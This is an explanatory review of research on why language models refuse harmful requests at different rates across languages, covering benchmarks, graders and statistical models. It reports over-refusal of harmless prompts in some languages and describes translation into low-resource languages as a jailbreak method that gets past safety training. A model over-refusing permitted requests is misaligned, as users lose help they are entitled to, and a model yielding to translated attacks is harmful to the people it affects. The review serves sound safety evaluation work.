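# Why the safety behavior of reasoning models changes with language

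## How models learn to refuse, and three explanations for differences between languages

Developers train large language models to decline requests for harmful help, but this training works unevenly across languages. A model may decline a request in English for help making an illegal drug, then start to answer the same request in Somali. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four openly available models with 100 prompts in each language. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B both refused all 100 prompts in English, but in Somali Llama refused 7 and Gemma refused 60. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

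### From raw text to a reasoning model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, mainly web pages and books. English usually makes up the largest share. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base of its R1 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, most of them Chinese or English. A language such as Somali makes up a tiny share of such a collection.

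After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One common method uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) builds a training set in which the preferred answer to a harmful request is always a refusal and the rejected answer gives the harmful help. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to refuse such requests.

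Most safety examples are in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

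A reasoning model gets additional training that teaches it to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. Reasoning models have much the same structure as earlier chat models, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, so the difference lies in the training. DeepSeek first had a model attempt mathematics, coding and logic problems many times. Simple programs checked the final answers, and training made successful attempts more likely. The reward did not constrain the content or language of the reasoning, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

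Safety training can come before or after this stage. Many developers start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. DeepSeek started from the pretrained base and rewarded harmlessness in a last round of training, after most of the reasoning training. To score harmlessness, it trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek scored both the trace and the final answer for harmlessness, but only the final answer for helpfulness. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow a similar overall recipe, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If a model writes its traces mostly in English or Chinese during that last round, most of its training in safe reasoning is in those languages.

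A single exchange can therefore involve three languages: the input language of the user's request, the reasoning language of the trace, and the response language of the final answer. For example, a user can write in Swahili and receive an answer in Swahili, while the trace is in English. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Matters* that the larger models they tested wrote the trace and the answer in different languages in over 90% of cases. Models tended to reason in the input language or a larger related one, such as Chinese, when given Japanese or Korean, and in English when given Swahili or Telugu.

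Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divide how a model answers a request into three steps. The model first puts the meaning of the request into its reasoning language, then reasons in that language, then writes the answer in the user's language. Errors can occur at any step. English is usually the better language for reasoning, but *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that the first step sometimes introduces translation errors that reasoning in the user's language would probably have avoided. Both papers studied questions with correct answers, mostly in mathematics and science. Harmful requests pass through the same three steps, so the division is useful here, but the results on mathematics may not hold for refusal.

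### What researchers measure

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It needs separate figures for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would look perfectly safe if only harmful requests were counted. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused similar shares of harmful prompts in Sinhala (41.4%) and Yoruba (43.5%). But it refused 11.6% of harmless prompts in Sinhala and 39.8% in Yoruba, so its refusals in Yoruba depended very little on whether a prompt was harmful.

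Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports that one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts. This figure depends on which prompts the testers count as harmless. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag asked safety experts fluent in the relevant languages to check a sample of their prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some apparent over-refusals were probably sensible caution.

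The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive an unsafe answer. It is easy to mistake this for the refusal rate turned upside down. But a model can also produce a deflection, an off-target or unusable answer that neither refuses nor helps. If a judge sorts every answer to a harmful request into one of these three groups, then

attack success rate = 100% − refusal rate − deflection rate.

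Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and answers the other 10% unsafely, while in another language it refuses 10%, deflects 85% and answers 5% unsafely. Its refusal rate is much lower in the second language, but its attack success rate is also half as high. Something similar happened in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), where three models refused none of the Yoruba prompts. The paper warns that low measured harm in a language like Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) also cautions that fewer refusals do not by themselves show that a model's safeguards have failed.

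High-resource languages have much text available for training and low-resource languages have little. Aziz and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, because developers seldom publish the mix of languages they trained on. They counted a language as high-resource above 1% and low-resource below 0.1%, which put Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba in the low group. They classed Polish as high-resource and Korean as medium-resource, but Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compared only European languages, classed Polish as low-resource, and Kang and colleagues classed Korean as high-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) adds that resource status has several dimensions, and lists speaker numbers and UNESCO status alongside a scale of training resources from 0 to 5. Averages for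 "low-resource languages" in different works may therefore cover quite different languages.

### Looking inside a model

All these measures use only what a model writes, but researchers with access to a model's internals can also look at its activations. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers based on the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. Researchers can record these for many harmful and harmless requests and check whether the two groups separate, for instance along a harmfulness direction, which is a line through the space of activations with harmful requests towards one end.

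This helps because two different failures produce the same unsafe answer. Aziz and colleagues distinguish between a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful and one that recognises the harm but fails to act on it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traced the two steps separately in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The internal change that produced a refusal was almost entirely independent of the signal that marked harm. However, researchers may be able to read harmfulness from the activations even if the model does not use that information. To show that a signal matters, they have to strengthen or remove it and see whether the refusals change.

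### Three explanations and their predictions

The data-scarcity explanation holds that safety weakens in languages where the model saw too little text or too few safety examples. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* separates the two shortages. A model that saw too little pretraining text in a language could be unable to follow a request or recognise its harm, while one that saw too few safety examples could understand the request but not have learned to decline it. German could have only the second shortage, because it is plentiful on the web but English-only safety training contains no German refusals. After such training, a model should be nearly as safe in German as in English if the amount of text is what matters, but less safe in German if safety examples are.

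Either way, the gap should grow with the amount of missing material and close when developers add it. Adding the material is a stronger test than correlating the gap with a language's share of the web, because testers also tend to have worse translations in languages with little text. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the stronger test by training copies of the same model on different mixtures of languages.

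Some results are hard to explain by scarcity alone. On one set of harmful requests, Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0% of the English originals unsafely but only 5.3% of the translated variants. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the unsafe rate rose from 0% on the originals to 13.7% on the variants. The variants also changed some details of the requests, so language may not fully explain these differences.

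The shared-representation explanation holds that safety training in English carries over to another language only to the extent that the language uses the same internal signals. If harmful requests in Somali activate the signal that English training tied to refusal, the model will refuse them even without Somali examples in its safety training. If they activate it only weakly, the signal may not reach the level that triggers a refusal. The explanation predicts that activations will still separate harmful from harmless requests in languages where refusal fails. It also predicts that lowering the threshold, or strengthening the signal while the model runs, will improve refusal without new safety data or changes to the trained model. Evidence against the explanation would be that activations don't separate the requests at all, or that strengthening the signal makes the model refuse harmless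 requests just as often as harmful ones.

The reasoning-language explanation applies only to models that write a trace. According to this explanation, safety depends on the language in which the model reasons and on what is lost between the trace and the answer. Its main prediction is that changing or replacing the trace will change the outcome. Tam and colleagues changed the reasoning language by starting the trace with a typical opening word, such as "Okay" for English. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole trace that a model wrote for, say, the Thai version of a request with the one it wrote for the English version. If the Thai answers become safer, the original traces were making them less safe. If nothing changes, the cause must be elsewhere, perhaps in the step from trace to answer, in which case one would expect safe traces followed by unsafe answers.

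When an experiment changes the reasoning language, any change in safety could come from worse reasoning in general. Models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) mostly ignored instructions to reason in Bengali or Yoruba, and when the researchers forced them to use Yoruba, their accuracy on knowledge questions dropped substantially. The reasoning language also cannot explain the whole safety gap between languages, because all four models in *SomaliBench Eval* refused far less often in Somali, and they are ordinary chat models without a separate reasoning stage.

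The explanations can also combine, since scarce text can prevent a language from sharing the signals that English uses. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark with measurements inside several models, found that the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell towards chance in the languages with the fewest resources, which leaves little signal for recalibration to use. More often, the signal was usable but too weakly connected to refusal. Scarce text can also affect the reasoning trace. On easy mathematics problems in Swahili, Qwen3-4B got 29.3% right, but it got 88.0% right when Kang and colleagues placed a correct English translation of the question at the start of the trace. The model could reason well enough in English, but it had often misread the Swahili.

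This overlap makes some successful repairs hard to interpret. If a model refuses properly after seeing examples in a new language, the examples may have made up for a shortage or only reset a threshold. The number of examples gives a clue. Aziz and colleagues calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language, far too few to teach a model a language. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on 2,889 pairs of answers per language, which could do much more than move a threshold.

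### Refusing a request and judging a dilemma

Judging a moral dilemma is a different task from refusing a request. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a case in which wealthy parents will support their son's pregnant girlfriend only if she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the case in English and sided with them when it did so in Chinese. Neither verdict is clearly right. The researchers compared models with human opinion, which was divided. Across 847 dilemmas from an online forum, the community found the person telling the story at fault in 53.6%. The researchers excluded refusals as invalid answers, so their results cover only verdicts.

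The three explanations do not apply equally to refusals and verdicts. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a drop in refusals is a failure of that training. A shortage of safety examples should therefore reduce refusals, but it gives no reason to expect a model to side with the parents rather than against them. In any case, English and Chinese both have plenty of training text. The reasoning-language explanation applies more easily to verdicts, and Li and colleagues tested it by varying the input language and the reasoning language separately. The comparison with bilingual people, who decide some dilemmas differently in a second language (the foreign-language effect), is also about verdicts, so separate evidence is needed to show that whatever changes those verdicts also weakens refusals.

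## Refusal rates measured in different languages

Researchers published the first large comparisons of refusals across languages in 2023 and 2024. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) lists all its non-English items as human translations or originals. Deng and colleagues found that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). XSafety, by Wenxuan Wang and colleagues, covers 14 categories of safety problem in ten languages, as *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) notes. Models also did much worse on it outside English, though *IndicSafe* describes its translations as automatic. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated harmful English requests into low-resource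 languages, which raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%.

Later figures are mostly lower. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of one open model with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages, ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. With only 75 English requests, zero unsafe answers is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%, so the real gap could be much smaller.

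### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, reports a much larger test, covering ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The research comes from Welo Data, a division of the translation company Welocalize. Welo Data sells multilingual testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The study counts only requests that a model answered safely in English:

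bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ requests answered safely in English.

Without this condition, a model that gives unsafe answers in every language would appear to have a language problem. Comparing unsafe rates between languages can also miss a real language problem. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests unsafely in English and 20 in another language, but only ten requests are in both groups. The unsafe rate is 20% in both languages, but the bypass rate is 12.5%, because switching languages gets unsafe answers to 10 of the 80 requests that the model answered safely in English.

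However, the bypass rate counts only changes from safe to unsafe. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some requests would also go from safe to unsafe on a second attempt in English, so language may not explain the whole rate.

The mean bypass rate, the share of safe outcomes that became unsafe after translation, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The risk was concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models.

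Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of tests with the same numbers of models and languages, names the language families. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. A model that answered 20% of requests unsafely in a low-resource Indo-European language would therefore answer about 29–32% unsafely in a Nilo-Saharan or Niger-Congo language. Word order, the only grammatical feature tested, made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggested that the pattern follows the amount of data available for each family, but they did not test this by varying the data.

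The same account shows why the gap between English and other languages is a poor measure of safety by itself. In the worst-affected group of models, the unsafe rate rose by 20–25 percentage points from English to low-resource languages. In another group it rose by less than 6 points, but those models gave many unsafe answers in every language, including English.

Machine translation complicates the finding about language families. Translation into a language with little available text can produce degenerate output, such as fragments or endless repetition. All the models received the same translations, so bad ones could shift every model's results in the same direction and create a shared ordering of families. Migone acknowledges this confound. The models also differed in which families were riskiest, and these differences remained significant under every control, so they are better evidence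 than the shared ordering that the models themselves play a part.

The study gives little support for ranking models. It applied the English condition in three ways that all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which was used, even though the responses were the same. Welo Data nevertheless publishes a safety leaderboard of nine models in 51 languages, and reports that every model was less safe outside English. The company chose the 50 prompts to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and favoured low-resource languages where earlier tests had found large gaps. The leaderboard therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary harmful request would succeed, though it can show how models handle known weak points.

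Other tests have found smaller gaps, or none. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Single translated requests were ineffective, even though three of the four languages belong to the Niger-Congo family. The difference could come from the models, the requests or the choice of languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

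### A joint test by government institutes

AI safety institutes and other government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint test in the months up to February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both now old. The English set had 699 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations of these prompts in nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations.

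The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that human annotators judged both safe and relevant. In French, the two models refused about 60% of prompts, but over 90% of their answers were acceptable on two of the three sets of prompts. Many acceptable answers gave harmless information instead of refusing.

Across languages, the mean acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report does not state which model had which rate. Every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. The effect of language appears much milder here than in the 78 low-resource languages, but most of the languages here have far more text available for training, and the two measures differ.

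The type of harm often mattered more than the language. Both models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, which are designed to make a model break its instructions, especially outside English. They did best on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages. The acceptability rate in English was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

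The chapters on individual languages give more detail, and the table adds how often human and automatic graders disagreed.

| Language | Result | Grader disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Jailbreaking succeeded in 63.7% of cases for one model (26.3% in English) and 33% for the other (23% in English) | 18.9% |
| Farsi | 21 answers were acceptable in English but not in Farsi; 6 were unacceptable in both | 8.9% |
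| French | Average gap from English of about 1 percentage point | 8.3% |
| Korean | About 50% of answers to jailbreaking prompts acceptable for at least one model | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | About 50% on jailbreaking for at least one model; the models differed by up to 31 points in some categories | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No significant difference from English in the frequency of unacceptable answers | 5% or less |

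The rows are not fully comparable. The Farsi and Cantonese tests left out the jailbreaking prompts, on which both models were weakest, so the good results in those languages may come partly from an easier test. The small average difference between French and English combines differences in opposite directions. Both models did 6–8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8–10 points better in English on jailbreaking. Some differences are too small to be meaningful. On another set of prompts, one model gave acceptable answers 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of about one prompt.

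Models sometimes answer in a different language from the prompt, so the score for one language can include answers written in another. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. On the largest set of Japanese prompts, 62% of one model's answers were in English. If a model is safer when it writes in English, this switching would make its Japanese score better than the score for its Japanese answers alone.

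### Automatic graders and human graders

Most large tests use a language model to grade the answers, because hundreds of thousands of answers in dozens of languages are too many for people to read. In the joint test, human annotators marked 81 of one model's 400 answers to Japanese prompts as unacceptable, but the automatic grader flagged only 41 of those. For the second model, it flagged 11 of 30. It never flagged an answer that the humans had accepted, so automatic grading alone would have lowered the measured rate of unacceptable answers from 20% to 10% for the first model and from 7.5% to under 3% for the second.

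The grader most often went wrong when a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. It also missed many refusals. In Japanese, it counted 67 for the first model, while the human annotators counted 152. In Farsi, where refusals often begin with an explanation, it detected refusals only when they came at the start of the answer. In Kiswahili, however, it counted significantly more refusals than the annotators did.

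Such errors distort comparisons between languages. In French, the grader and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases. Using only the automatic grades would have made Japanese look much safer relative to French than people judged it to be. Disagreement was also high in Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), so a shortage of text in a language does not reliably predict where a grader will fail.

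Human grades also have problems because most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. The Japanese team notes that the annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the automatic grader had rated it. French and English annotators sometimes judged similar answers differently. But Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers.

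### Refusals of harmless requests

Models can also refuse too often in low-resource languages. *IndicSafe*, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri of Oracle, tests ten mostly older models in 12 South Asian languages. A team wrote 500 prompts in English on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. In each language, 125 of the prompts are harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala.

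Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts, the highest refusal rate in the study. Across all models and languages, the refusal rate for the harmless controls was much lower, at 4–9%. Mistral and Qwen models also refused a disproportionate share of harmless prompts in Tamil, Odia and Bengali.

These refusals did not come with greater safety. Across harmful and harmless prompts combined, Mistral-7B refused 35.3% and answered 45.5% unsafely. Grok-3 refused only 12.4% and answered 1.0% unsafely, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 27.1% and answered 2.6% unsafely. Making Mistral-7B more cautious overall would make it refuse more harmless prompts.

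In the study, all translations of a prompt received the same safety label in 12.8% of cases. This measure is strict, which makes the inconsistency look worse than it is. An automatic grader, GPT-4o, labeled each answer as one of four types (safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous), and a prompt counted as inconsistent if even one of the twelve languages got a different label. If each translation independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would get it only about 14% of the time (0.85 to the twelfth power). Some disagreements were also harmless, because the definition of "safe" included appropriate refusals, so two equally cautious answers could get different labels.

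The ambiguous answers are harder to interpret. They made up 12.4% of all answers, but 53.8% of a Qwen model's answers in Odia. They included incomplete answers, and the researchers had capped each answer at 200 tokens. Many models need more tokens for a word in a South Asian script than for an English word, so the cap may have cut off more answers in some languages than in others. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators fairly well on a sample of 3,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

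### What developers publish

Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced. The system cards published with new models could provide current figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on multilingual performance, but its three benchmarks (GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE) measure knowledge and understanding, not refusals. The chapter on harmful requests has headings for single requests, harmless requests and longer conversations, but none for languages. The card's summary describes high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and few refusals of benign ones, without breaking either down by language. A good overall figure could hide a weak result in a language that makes up a small part of the test.

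The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, estimates in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10–20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. The brief recommends reporting separate results for each language and type of harm instead of a single score, and checking automatic graders in every language before relying on them.

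Translating more English prompts would fill only part of the gap. According to the brief, translated benchmarks can miss harms that have no English equivalent, and the same answer can be more dangerous in a country with weaker controls on biological materials. Context can also make a test prompt invalid. In the joint test, one prompt was meant to elicit a copyright violation involving T. S. Eliot's poems. The Cantonese annotator worked from Canadian law, under which the copyright had already expired, so the prompt asked for nothing illegal.

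### Different causes behind the same rate

A rate does not show why an answer was unsafe or harmless. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages but often still answered harmless ones, which suggests that a general loss of ability is not the only cause. But models can also produce few harmful answers because they do not understand the requests, as with the Yoruba prompts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined harmful requests to ten models that could call an outside tool to retrieve information. When the models answered without the tool, 2.0% of their responses were harmful. Among the smaller models, refusals made up 65.5% of responses without the tool in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. In many of the other responses, the model had not understood the request or could not answer in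 the language.

The same study shows that testing only a model's direct answers can miss harmful behavior that involves tools. Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful direct answers in any of the seven languages, and all its harmful output came after it had called the tool. Gemma-4-31B also gave harmful answers directly, in 1.7–24.5% of cases depending on the language, most often in Igbo.

In a commercial chatbot, the failure may come from a filter rather than the model. Many products use filters to screen requests and answers, and these can also work less well in some languages. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether the weaker results outside English come from models, filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because retraining the model will not repair a filter that fails to recognise harmful text in Yoruba.

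## Separating unsafe answers from misunderstanding and bad translation

An unsafe answer in Swahili can have several causes. The model may be bad at refusing unsafe requests in every language, or most models may answer that particular request. Models may also do worse in Swahili generally, or the translation may have hidden the harm in this one request. An attack success rate counts all these cases together. Test scores pose a similar problem because they depend on both the pupil and the questions. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates the pupil's ability and the questions' difficulty separately.

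### A statistical model of safe answers

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Max Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo of Stanford University, applies this theory to refusals. Language models take the place of pupils, harmful prompts take the place of questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. The symbols mean the following:

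- θ is the model's general safety.
- δ adjusts the model's safety for the language, and is negative if the model is less safe there than in English.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English. Models are more likely to answer a prompt with a high β unsafely.
- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language, beyond γ.
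- α is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that α = 1, θ + δ = 0.9 and β = −2. In English, the sum in square brackets is 0.9 − (−2) = 2.9, so the probability of a safe answer is about 95%. In another language with γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.0, the sum falls to 1.6 and the probability to about 83%. Unsafe answers become about three times as common, mostly because of this prompt rather than the language in general. If α were 2.72, the average in the study, and the other values stayed the same, the probability would be over 99.9% in English and about 98.7% in the other language.

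The data alone cannot determine all these values, because the predictions would stay the same if γ for a language rose by 0.5 and every τ in that language fell by 0.5. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts, out of 315, that behaved most alike across languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for those. They tested this method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had a gap. When half of the prompts had gaps like those in the real data, 27% of the chosen prompts had a gap, compared with 50% for random picks. But when every gap made a prompt harder, the method did worse than random picking, and 60% of the chosen prompts had a gap. The values of τ are therefore better for finding unusual prompts than for measuring exactly how much harder a prompt has become.

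The equation also assumes that a prompt has the same discrimination, α, in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using about 100 models and translated mathematics and knowledge questions. For the mathematics questions, agreement between languages was moderate on which were hardest (0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1) but very low on which had the highest discrimination (0.19). If the same is true of harmful prompts, some of the effect attributed to τ could be due to a change in α.

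### Models that were least safe in English

The Stanford team used the MultiJail prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in each family. They ran each model at up to four settings for how random its output was, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times per language, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and two of the researchers agreed with its safe or unsafe verdict on 93–97% of a sample of 300.

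The 22 configurations that did worse in English than in low-resource languages were also less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Configurations of the same model behave very similarly, so counting models is more informative than counting configurations. With only one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so most of the evidence for this finding comes from Grok. GPT models followed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

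Grok's reasoning and non-reasoning configurations differed a lot:

| Grok configurations | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Eight non-reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Eight reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

The reasoning configurations were much safer in both languages, and the difference between English and Bengali shrank from 16.6 to 3.2 points, with English still less safe. The comparison did not vary the language of the reasoning trace, so it can't show whether that language matters. The two kinds of configuration may also differ in their safety training.

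Koyejo and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, where English was the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations. This makes the result less likely to be peculiar to MultiJail. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations now did, so the choice of prompts affects which models look less safe in English. The researchers do not know why English was the least safe language in these configurations, but the prompts may work best in English because people wrote them in it.

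Across the ten repeated attempts, answers also varied more in low-resource languages, where a model more often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. A test that collects one answer per prompt is therefore less reliable in these languages, where most people expect problems.

### How much bad translation explains

After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were clearly harder than in English, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Automatic measures of translation quality had a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, which means they explain about 1% of its variation (the square of the correlation).

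Native speakers also rated the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and their ratings had an even weaker correlation with τ. They found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations, so bad translation could not explain much. Nobody rated the Javanese and Swahili translations, although these languages had the most prompts with a gap. The 1% figure also may not apply to benchmarks with worse translations.

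A few bad translations had very large effects. An English prompt about how to hot-wire a car became a question about how to warm one up in Bengali, and τ for that prompt was 8.2. In another Bengali prompt, "drugs" became "medicine". Such errors can make a model look unsafe for answering a question that the translation had made harmless. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, each in a different language. Removing a few prompts could therefore change a benchmark's list of worst failures much more than its average.

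Some prompts had large gaps despite perfect translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for a senator's Social Security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. The sample is small and the judgement subjective, so such mismatches are only a plausible explanation for some of the gaps.

### Testing whether a model understood

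The Stanford model has no term for an answer that is harmless only because the language model misread the request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy tested understanding directly in their tool-use study, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, by asking each model to summarise each of 296 harmful requests in one English sentence without carrying it out. GPT-4o then judged whether each summary stated the request's original goal.

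| Models | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili | Lao | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 99.2% | 93.6% | 82.3% | 10.0% | 44.0% | 27.1% | 48.4% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 99.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 78.2% | 92.9% | 83.4% |
| Four commercial models | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 90.8% | 94.7% | 91.8% |

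Even on the Igbo requests that passed the strictest translation checks, the small models recovered the goal only 14.2% of the time, so poor translation does not explain their low figures.

In the main experiment, each request came with the address of an English web page containing the harmful help, and the model could call a tool to fetch the page. In English, the small models called the tool for 61.7% of harmful requests and 97.2% of harmless ones. In Igbo, they barely distinguished between the two, calling it for 92.2% of harmful requests and 93.7% of harmless ones. Commercial models also called the tool for more harmful requests in Igbo (73.3%) than in English (39.1%). Translating the Igbo requests into English beforehand lowered the commercial models' rate to 50.0%, which removed about two-thirds of the increase.

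After fetching the page, small and commercial models changed in opposite directions:

| Models and languages | Harmful answers | Refusals | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| Small models, four lower-resource languages | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Commercial models, English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Commercial models, four lower-resource languages | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

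The small models gave fewer harmful answers outside English, but this doesn't show that they became safer. They refused slightly less often, and many more of their answers were vague, confused or garbled. The commercial models usually understood the requests but refused fewer of them than in English.

Nawal and colleagues also matched each answer to the result of the understanding test, leaving out copyright requests, where harm means reproducing protected text. When the small models had understood the request, the rate of harmful answers was 71.0% in the lower-resource languages and 67.9% in English. When they had not understood it, the rate was 53.7% in the lower-resource languages and 63.8% in English. This is good evidence that misunderstanding lowered the measured harm. Still, more than half of the answers to misunderstood requests were harmful, probably because the fetched page already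 contained the harmful help.

The understanding test and the answers came from separate runs, so a model could have misread a request in one run and understood it in the other. An automatic grader sorted the harmless answers into refusals and failures, and no human checked its labels. Some vague answers may also have been deliberate attempts to avoid helping.

### Deflection in African languages

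*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores deflection as a separate outcome. The benchmark covers English and seven African languages, and includes both direct translations of English prompts and prompts with African places, institutions and situations. GPT-4.1 labeled each answer as jailbroken (unsafe), refused or deflected.

Averaged over 16 models, the attack success rate was only slightly higher in the African languages (17.2%) than in English (15.8%). But refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%. Most of the lost refusals became deflections, answers that were neither harmful nor useful, which rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

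Native speakers labeled a smaller sample by hand, with 50 prompts per language and five models. The table gives their majority verdicts.

| Language | Refused | Unsafe | Deflected |
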